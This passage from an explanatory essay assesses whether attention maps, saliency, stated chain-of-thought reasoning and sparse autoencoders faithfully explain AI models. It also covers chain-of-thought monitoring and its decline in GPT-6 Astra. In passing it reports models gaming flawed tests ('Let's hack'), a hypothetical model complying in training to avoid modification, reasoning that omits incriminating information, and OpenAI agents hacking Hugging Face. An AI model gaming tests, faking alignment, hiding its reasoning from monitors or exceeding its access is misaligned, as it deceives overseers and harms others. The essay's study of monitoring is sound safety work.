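Very small models also scored as unfaithful, for an unrelated reason. Many of them preferred a particular letter, so they chose option A with reasoning and option A without it. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues measured how often a model chose the same letter after they had shuffled the options, and divided by that:

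corrected score = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling).

The correction sharply lowered the small models' scores. Across all models and question sets, the corrected scores also rose with accuracy. A linear fit to accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore cautioned against using the measure to assess faithfulness.

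However, the correction creates part of this relationship. With four options, a model that always chooses A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and again when the options are shuffled, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but shuffling moves the correct option to a different letter three times out of four, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. The 74% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The objection doesn't depend on it, because the calculation for the ARC questions supports the same point without any correction.

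Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may have the information in their reasoning steps stored in their weights, and may use it without writing it out. They propose finding the weights that store each step, altering them and checking whether the answer gets worse. If it does, the written reasoning could describe a real process even though deleting it doesn't change the answer. Editing the text can't show whether a model is doing this or making up its reasons.

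### Removing one step at a time

In March 2026, a study extended these tests to 16 models, including commercial ones whose weights are not public. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split each reasoning text into sentences and calculated two shares. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when the model sees them alone. The question stays in the prompt both times. They combine the two as

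score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Suppose a text has six sentences. Removing either of two of them changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself to produce the answer. The score is then 2/6 × 5/6 = 0.28. The table shows some results for film-review sentiment and GSM8K word problems.

| Model | Sentiment, necessity | Sentiment, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
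|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" if it improves accuracy and its steps are necessary, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no particular step is necessary, and "decoration" if it doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step is necessary. They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving reasoning problems. Their best examples are OpenAI's o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek's R1.

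The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. Sentiment has only two labels, so random guessing would match the model's original label half the time. With one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini matched it in only 1.6% of cases, even though it could still read the review. Shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both figures would make sense if the testing program often failed to find an answer in the reply and counted this as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had found a similar fault on another task. When they corrected the program that read Claude Opus's answers on AG News, accuracy rose from 27% to 86% and necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

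The main example of scaffolding has the same problem. Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on mathematics without reasoning and 94 percentage points higher with it. Without reasoning, it scored 3% on sentiment, and 0% when the researchers tried other prompts. They concluded that Kimi can't answer without reasoning. But a model that couldn't judge the reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing, so it seems more likely that the scores were low because its answers were unreadable.

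Unreadable answers would raise necessity, so they can't explain the low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Those models could probably do without almost any single sentence of their reasoning. But they could also read the review and classify it unaided, so the accuracy objection applies again. Redundancy is another possible cause, as it was when Serrano and Smith erased attention weights. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation, arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. Their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum, not the minimum, and two lines that each lead to the answer are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

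A smaller experiment in the same study is more informative because it varies the questions. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 reviews with a single clue to the sentiment and 100 with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. With conflicting clues, necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the evidence is balanced, removing one sentence can change the answer. The same model may therefore depend on its written reasoning for one review and not for another.

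### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process a prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes circuit tracing, in which researchers look for patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, then trace how these patterns influence one another and the output. They can test the result by changing the patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, patterns for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those patterns with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

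They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people but had to develop its own method for doing it.

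This explanation is plausible but clearly unfaithful. However, the model gave it after answering, in reply to a separate question, and hadn't written out the steps beforehand. The example therefore doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer would also be wrong.

Anthropic's other examples do involve reasoning written before the answer. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the activations included the intermediate step the model had written down, finding the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is the weakest finding, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation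 even for short prompts. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of human work, so these are case studies, which don't show how common each behaviour is.

A method that takes less computation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which option a model would finally choose from its activations during only the first part of its reasoning. They compared the probes with two other methods at the same points in the text. The first was to cut the reasoning short and ask the model for its answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done. In the second, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

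On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and the shortened texts revealed the final answer well before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at about the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between methods by comparing how fast their accuracy rose. If a probe's accuracy goes from 90% to 100% over the whole text while Gemini's goes from 20% to 100%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, and the gap is 0.7.

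| Model and questions | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between shortened text and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the gap almost vanished for R1, but about half of it remained for GPT-OSS. The gap is the difference between two slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe were always 20 points ahead of the text.

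Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". In one example, a probe predicted R1's answer to a question about the phrase "New World Order" with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 wrote that two versions of the language differed.

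More generally, reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of R1's steps in texts where the probe had been confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other texts. This is some evidence that these events reflect real uncertainty, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a great deal. The researchers also found that neither the text nor the probe's prediction consistently changed first.

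"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of these texts. A person who is nearly sure of an answer may still check the alternatives, and a reader who sees only the checking can't yet name the answer. The text doesn't show how confident the model already is. The gap also depends on Gemini, which could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model might not use that information. Shortened texts partly address this problem, because the model itself gives the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, went further and changed the activations. They studied decisions about whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. Their probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed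 the activations along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. The wide range suggests that an early decision was sometimes only a tendency, which the model could still overcome.

### A task with known steps

Nobody knows the true steps behind a model's answer to a science question, so Lanham and colleagues could not say exactly what an edit to the written reasoning ought to change. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using a task in which every correct intermediate step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model reads a list of swaps and writes out the contents of all four boxes after each swap.

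Suppose the boxes start as ABCD and the swaps are between boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. The correct contents after each swap are BACD, BCAD and BCDA. Someone changes the first line of the model's reasoning from BACD to DACB, and the model continues. If it relies on the written line, it should write DCAB and then DCBA. If it ignores that line and works from the original list, it should still end with BCDA.

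Xin ran 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps on 25 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. The share also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 27% to 98%, and in the Llama 3 family, from 7% to 73%. Further training after the initial training on text made almost no difference for Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters.

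The 2023 finding was that larger models depend less on their reasoning, but the capable models here depended on it because they couldn't do the task without writing down the steps. On problems with four or more swaps, they averaged 4.1% when they had to answer immediately. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time, since four letters can be in 24 orders. Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model, by contrast, could answer 96% of the easier ARC questions without reasoning.

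Xin's study therefore weakens the general claim that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. It also complicates the accuracy objection. Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models seemed to depend less on their written reasoning, but in the box task more accurate models depended on it more. The correlation between following the edit and tracking the boxes correctly was 0.99. Xin presents this as confirming the earlier link with accuracy, but the relationship runs in the opposite direction. A dependence score means little unless the tester also reports how well the model does without reasoning.

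The claim that dependence itself grows with size is less secure. To follow an edit, a model must get every remaining swap right. With ten swaps left and 95% accuracy on each, it will reach the expected answer only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if it relies completely on the written line. Xin tried to correct for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. The increase with size remained, but this correction doesn't remove errors made after the edit. The smallest Qwen3 model, in its further-trained version, returned to the true sequence in only 3% of cases. In 55% it wrote some other wrong sequence, and in 24% it gave no readable answer. It seems to have lost track of the boxes rather than solved the problem independently of the text.

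No model returned to the true sequence more than 6% of the time, which is a firmer result. In mathematics, models often do recover from errors. Ashwath Vaithinathan Aravindan and Mayank Kejriwal (2026), whom Xin cites, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models, and the larger models lost much less accuracy. A wrong product usually conflicts with numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate it. In the box task, a model would have to redo every earlier swap without writing anything down. A model may ignore an inserted mistake because it doesn't use its written reasoning, or because it checks that reasoning against the question. Both counted as signs of unfaithfulness in the 2023 test.

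The box task is artificial, and Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the results may not extend to models that write thousands of tokens before answering. The limit of four swaps may also rise. On problems with only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest further-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects models to depend less on the text once they can do longer sequences internally, and recommends tracking their accuracy without written steps as an early sign of this change.

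## Stated reasoning as evidence for monitoring

Stated reasoning can be used to explain a model's answer, which requires the text to be faithful, or to help detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a given behaviour from what the model writes. In monitoring, the reader is usually an automated system, often another language model, which flags suspicious cases for people or software to review or block.

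### How an incomplete text can be useful evidence

Suppose a model writes code for 1,000 tasks and cheats on 50 of them, producing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Its reasoning mentions the trick in 30 of those cases but not in the other 20. A monitor that flags every mention of such a trick catches the 30 cases and also raises 19 false alarms, for instance when the model considers a shortcut and rejects it.

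| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cheated | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model did not cheat | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

As an explanation of the code, the reasoning fails in 40% of the cases where the model cheated. But a reviewer who checked 49 tasks at random would expect to find two or three cases of cheating, while one who checked the 49 alarms would find 30. In terms of odds,

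odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate) = 50/950 × 0.60/0.02 = 30/19.

An alarm therefore raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 61%. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, lowering it only to 2.1%. A developer who took it as proof of honest work would miss 20 cases. An alarm is also less likely to be correct when cheating is rarer. If the model cheated on 5 tasks in 1,000, the same monitor would catch three of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

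Even a text that misrepresents the model can be useful to a monitor, like Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation highlighter.

### The argument that stated reasoning is not an explanation

In 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They were responding to a common practice. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, they estimated that 244 also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

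1. A trustworthy explanation must be sound, causally relevant and complete.
2. Stated reasoning often fails to meet these requirements.
3. The failures stem partly from how transformers compute, so better models may not remove them.
4. Stated reasoning therefore can't show by itself why a model gave an answer.

In the first premise, "sound" means that the reasoning meets the standards of its subject, such as logic or the law. This is a broader test than whether the reasoning reports what the output depended on. If the bank had admitted in its refusal letter that the postcode was decisive, the letter would have been faithful in the narrower sense, but a lawyer might still have rejected the reasoning as discriminatory. An accurate report of a bad reason is the most useful text a model can write for a monitor.

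A stated reason is causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. To be complete, the text must disclose all the relevant causes. Barez and colleagues don't require the text to match the computation step by step, which partly anticipates the objection that Zaman and Srivastava later raised about incomplete texts. But a text that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is still incomplete by this looser standard, because the hint is a relevant cause.

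For the second premise, they give an example of unsound reasoning about a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model may write that the hypotenuse is 16 cm, which would make the perimeter 33 cm, but then use the correct value of 13 cm without comment and give the right perimeter, 30 cm. Their evidence that stated reasoning is incomplete comes mainly from hint tests such as Turpin and colleagues', in which biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

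The evidence on causal relevance is weaker. In one of their examples, a model still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its explanation of √144. They conclude that the model wasn't relying on the step, but redundancy could also explain the result. They also describe research showing that models can reach the same answer by several routes.

Redundancy also supports Barez and colleagues' third premise. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the result, recognise the 8 times table and calculate the quotient, all in parallel, but the text can describe only one sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this account comes mainly from smaller models. The account gives good reason to expect omissions, but it doesn't show which ones would mislead someone with a particular question.

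The failures show that stated reasoning is not sufficient for interpreting a model, because a reader usually can't tell from the text whether it is unfaithful. Nor is it necessary if there is some other way to interpret the model, such as changing its activations. Barez and colleagues discuss such methods but concede that they are resource-intensive and can be hard for even experts to interpret.

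Stated reasoning can still be useful. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using it to communicate with models, but test whether its steps affect the answer before relying on it as an explanation. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the stated reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who took this as an explanation would look for the wrong fault. A monitor with access to the camera recording could still use the mismatch between the recording and the text to flag that something had gone wrong.

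### The case for monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper. It accepts that stated reasoning is incomplete but argues that monitoring it can still add a valuable layer of safety. This position is compatible with that of Barez and colleagues, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

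One argument for monitoring stated reasoning is that training a model with a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't directly encourage its reasoning to look harmless, although it doesn't directly encourage faithful reasoning either. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training has discouraged in the model's answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Researchers have also used stated reasoning to find faults in the tests, such as bugs in the software that runs them.

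Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's stated reasoning might reveal information useful for monitoring. The model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to, or it may be unable to do the task without writing. They consider the first reason less reliable, because a model that doesn't need the text may stop writing down what matters.

### Tasks that require writing

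The argument from necessity depends on how information moves through a transformer. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. Suppose a model has four layers and each can work out one swap in Xin's box task. After four swaps the computation has reached the top layer and can't go back to the first. But if the model writes down what is in the boxes, those tokens enter at the first layer on the next pass, and it can work out more swaps from there. With L layers and T written tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain of layer computations grows from L to

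L × (T + 1).

Real layers don't each perform exactly one swap, but Xin's models did hit such a limit when they had to answer without writing. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than the layers can perform in one pass, some of the information used to reach the answer has to pass through the text.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn to use language from human writing. This observation about current models doesn't follow from their architecture. A model could in principle give words private meanings, and some relevant reasoning could still take place outside the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) goes too far when it describes difficult tasks as "forcing models to reveal their reasoning". The paper proposes using a language model to rate how easy the text is to follow (legibility) and how much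 of the reasoning it contains (coverage).

Simple hints don't test the argument from necessity. To follow a note that a professor favours option B, a model only has to copy a letter, which it can do in a single pass. A hint test therefore measures how likely a model is to mention an influence that it could have used without writing anything. A commenter on the forum page *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which discusses Anthropic's hint test, makes this objection. The commenter's hope for monitoring rests on cases that require long reasoning, such as a model working out that it should comply during training to avoid being modified. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that stated reasoning can be highly informative despite being unfaithful.

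A hint could be too complex for a model to use without writing out its work. Suppose the hint gives the answer only as the result of 30 successive calculations, too many for the model to do in one pass. To use it, the model would have to write down at least some intermediate results, and a reader would have a good chance of noticing them. Low rates of mentioning simple hints don't show how often models would reveal that they used a hint like this.

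How much protection this gives depends on whether harmful behaviour requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do, because they involve planning and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. Bias like the loan model's does not require long reasoning, because a postcode could influence a language model's loan decisions in a single pass. The argument therefore doesn't help an auditor looking for discrimination.

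The opportunity is also fragile because training can reduce what the text reveals. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.

### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

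Two papers from November 2026 examine what such measurements should include. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Their definition of monitorability requires a specified monitor to detect a specified property more accurately than a baseline, on cases that weren't used to develop the monitor.

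In the first study, an open model with 14 billion parameters analysed code for security flaws. Researchers trained a probe to detect whether the model's reasoning identified a flaw, then removed the corresponding pattern from the model's activations. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. A jury of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, based on the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

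In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a text would cause a memory overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The study shows that readable text doesn't help a monitor that lacks the expertise to judge it. It is less convincing as evidence that a monitor failed to use faithful reasoning, because removing the pattern had only a borderline significant effect (p = 0.051) and Li and colleagues don't claim to have fully established that the reasoning was faithful.

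Their second study used questions with a false hint from an authority. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 selected cases. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the hint's effect inside the model failed, so the monitor's success didn't depend on understanding that mechanism. It may not have depended on the stated reasoning either, because comparing the final answer with the correct one would also have classified all 22 cases correctly. The monitor had access to the correct answer, and the model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the correct answer in all the others.

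Li and colleagues propose that researchers list every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and say whether they have tested or assumed each one. They imagine a university that audits an AI tutor for deference to authority. Based on the second study, the university could use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but it shouldn't show students the tutor's stated reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. Even flagging needs a qualification, because a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have the correct answers.

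### What developers disclose

The other November paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), looks at what AI companies publish. It identifies five conditions for monitoring and recommends an indicator for each. Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates after scoring them for qualities such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed, and gave all three the same ratings.

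| Condition | What developers should disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and complex tasks require it | Access to the full text and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It is faithful | Results from several tests, each for a different kind of failure | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
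| The reasoning adds to what actions reveal | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each of them. Their ratings support this less strongly, since they rate the disclosures for four of the five as only partial. The companies also use different definitions and tests, so readers can't directly compare their figures. Because most results come from developers' private tests, Davies and Bearman also recommend an audit by outsiders with deeper access. Several developers have set some precedent for this by sharing full reasoning texts with METR under agreed terms.

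The last condition in the table most directly tests whether stated reasoning is worth monitoring. In Li and colleagues' second study, comparing monitoring with and without the reasoning would have shown no benefit from including it, because the final answer was enough. OpenAI first published such a comparison alongside a new model in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Davies and Bearman also describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring stated reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own assessment of a hypothetical, but it shows that the benefit also depends on whether anyone is monitoring the relevant model.

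### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model, and that the new model is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, including tests in which nobody instructed the model to hide anything.

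In these tests, Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions asked whether a hint or another change had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether its output had a certain property, such as code that cheated. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. The main score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears, apart from a correction for noisy cases. The monitor in the cheating example would score 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59, while one that raised an alarm on every task would score 1 × 0 = 0.

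Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs, which is good evidence that the reasoning still helps monitoring. But at most reasoning lengths, monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter and less informative texts, some of them empty or nearly empty. In most tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length. This helps identify the cause, but a monitor has to work with the texts the model actually writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's texts were much shorter than Sol's, and its monitoring scores were lower in almost every test.

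The length of the reasoning didn't explain everything. Astra's answers to a set of health questions changed when the prompt included a patient's opinion, but even its longer reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Hint tests were designed to find this kind of omission. On the same questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed an improvement in the answers.

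OpenAI also concludes that Astra has less need to write down its reasoning, as Xin had expected of more capable models. If this continues, fewer tasks will be hard enough for the argument from necessity to apply.

OpenAI describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research, but says the results also show the importance of auditing methods that don't depend on stated reasoning. It says it won't let monitorability degrade further beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Google DeepMind has reported a similar problem with Gemini 4 Argon. According to Davies and Bearman, the company finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones but still considers its reasoning legible and informative.

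OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. Davies and Bearman note that the reported decline in monitorability drew significant scrutiny but did not prevent the release, which suggests that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

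## How to test a new claim of free interpretability

The decline in Astra's monitorability shows that evidence from one model may not hold for the next. Anyone told that a new by-product explains a model therefore needs repeatable tests. The experiments on attention, saliency maps and stated reasoning provide such tests, but researchers designed them separately and often disagreed about the results. Many disagreements were about whether an explanation predicted the effect of a change, or whether the change was fair.

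### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues turn these two points into conditions for a faithful attribution, which they call agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts what an intervention will do before anyone runs the altered model:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance. Validity means that the model has trained on altered inputs or internal states of the kind that the intervention produces.

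Suppose an attribution for the loan model implies that blanking out the postcode will raise the predicted chance of repayment by 0.30. The figure actually rises from 0.35 to 0.70, so the error is 0.05. The attribution satisfies agreement if the tolerance is 0.10 but not if it is 0.02. But the test isn't valid, because the bank's records contained no blank postcodes. The bank could fix this by blanking out random fields during training. Madsen and colleagues did something similar with their own language model, which learned to fill in randomly masked tokens.

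They present removal methods as violating the validity condition, and gradients, sparse autoencoders and chain of thought as violating the agreement condition. But whether a given explanation agrees with a given model should be measured case by case.

The validity condition is also too strict to use as it stands. Hardly any model has trained on shuffled attention weights or edited activations, so it would rule out most experiments on by-products, including those with favourable results. A practical substitute is to pair each intervention with a control of the same size, as Serrano and Smith did when they erased a random attention weight as well as the highest one. If the control does as much damage, the model may be reacting only to the disturbance.

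### Seven steps

The steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. State what the by-product should predict. Before looking at examples, write down which change should alter the output, and how. A claim that no result could contradict fails at this point. Early papers on attention named no such result, so Jain and Wallace had to work out the predictions themselves.
2. Compare it with a random or untrained model. If the explanation looks the same or scores as well when the weights are random, it doesn't show what the model learned. Weight randomization revealed this problem in guided backpropagation.
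3. Check that the model needs the component at all. Remove it or replace it with something constant. If performance holds up, the component can't account for that performance. On AG News, uniform attention weights did almost as well as learned ones.
4. Intervene on it and measure the output, with a control of the same size. The claim is in trouble if the output doesn't change as predicted, or if the control changes it just as much. Shuffling attention weights, for example, often left the prediction almost unchanged.
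5. Try it where someone has planted the true cause. It can fail by missing the cause, or by reporting a cause that the model ignores. Planted bugs exposed both errors in saliency maps, and hint tests exposed omissions in stated reasoning.
6. Test it on the task people want it for, against a simple baseline. If the baseline does as well, the by-product adds nothing to that task. Most saliency maps failed this test on chest X-rays, where the baseline was an average outline.
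7. Repeat the tests after further training and on new architectures. If the result disappears, as DINO's clean object outlines did in its successor, the claim holds only for the models already tested.

In the table, "mixed" means results differed between methods, models or tasks. "Untested" means the main studies skipped the step or the step doesn't apply.

| Step | Attention weights | Saliency maps | Stated reasoning |
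|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear prediction | Failed: early claims made none | Mixed: exact for tiny changes, vague for larger ones | Mixed: vague as an explanation, specific for monitoring |
| 2. Random model | Untested | Mixed: gradient maps changed, guided backpropagation often did not | Passed, with other trained models as the comparison |
| 3. Need | Mixed: useful for diabetes, hardly for AG News | Untested: the map plays no part in the output | Mixed: raised accuracy in algebra, not in easy science |
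| 4. Intervention | Mixed: the top weight mattered more than a random one, but seldom changed the label | Mixed: covering bright areas lowered scores, but attributions often failed to predict smaller changes | Mixed: answers followed edits in the box task, rarely in easy science |
| 5. Planted cause | Untested | Mixed: found a pasted background, missed a blur | Mixed: models mentioned about 25% to 90% of the hints they used |
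| 6. Useful task | Mixed: outlined objects in DINO, aligned words poorly | Failed on X-rays for most methods | Passed for monitoring |
| 7. New models | Mixed: induction heads recurred, clean outlines did not | Mixed: results varied with the network | Mixed: still helpful in Astra, but less informative |

Stated reasoning needs a different comparison in step 2, because an untrained language model writes only random tokens, and any fluent text would look better than that. Mayne and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, with an explanation from another trained model that gave the same answer.

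The missing test of attention in step 5 would be easy to run. Researchers could add a marker word to film reviews so that it determines the label in one training set and is unrelated to the label in another. A useful attention map should highlight the marker only in the model that relies on it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Sparse autoencoders belong here because they are meant to provide something similar to free interpretability, a list of readable concepts from a model that nobody trained to produce one. They are not strictly free, because researchers have to train them separately on the finished model's activations.

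The method assumes that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. An autoencoder takes an activation x, computes a long list of numbers z that are mostly zero, and uses them to rebuild x:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Each d is a direction learned in training, and each position in the list is called a latent. A typical training loss is

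‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second part keeps most latents at zero. A language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where the latent is active in other text.

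In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on randomized versions of them. Some versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had the weights from before training. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

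In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Random networks can score well because they still process the same word consistently. For example, an autoencoder can find a latent that is active only on "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" accurately describes that latent even though the network has learned nothing about days. The noise in the control removes this consistency.

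To look for more abstract latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is one token's share of the activation. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomized ones. The autoencoders had therefore found a difference that the auto-interpretability score missed.

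Some earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that most words are. They concede that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation in a random network, which resembles the defence of integrated gradients. Even so, an autoencoder's output doesn't have to reflect anything the model learned.

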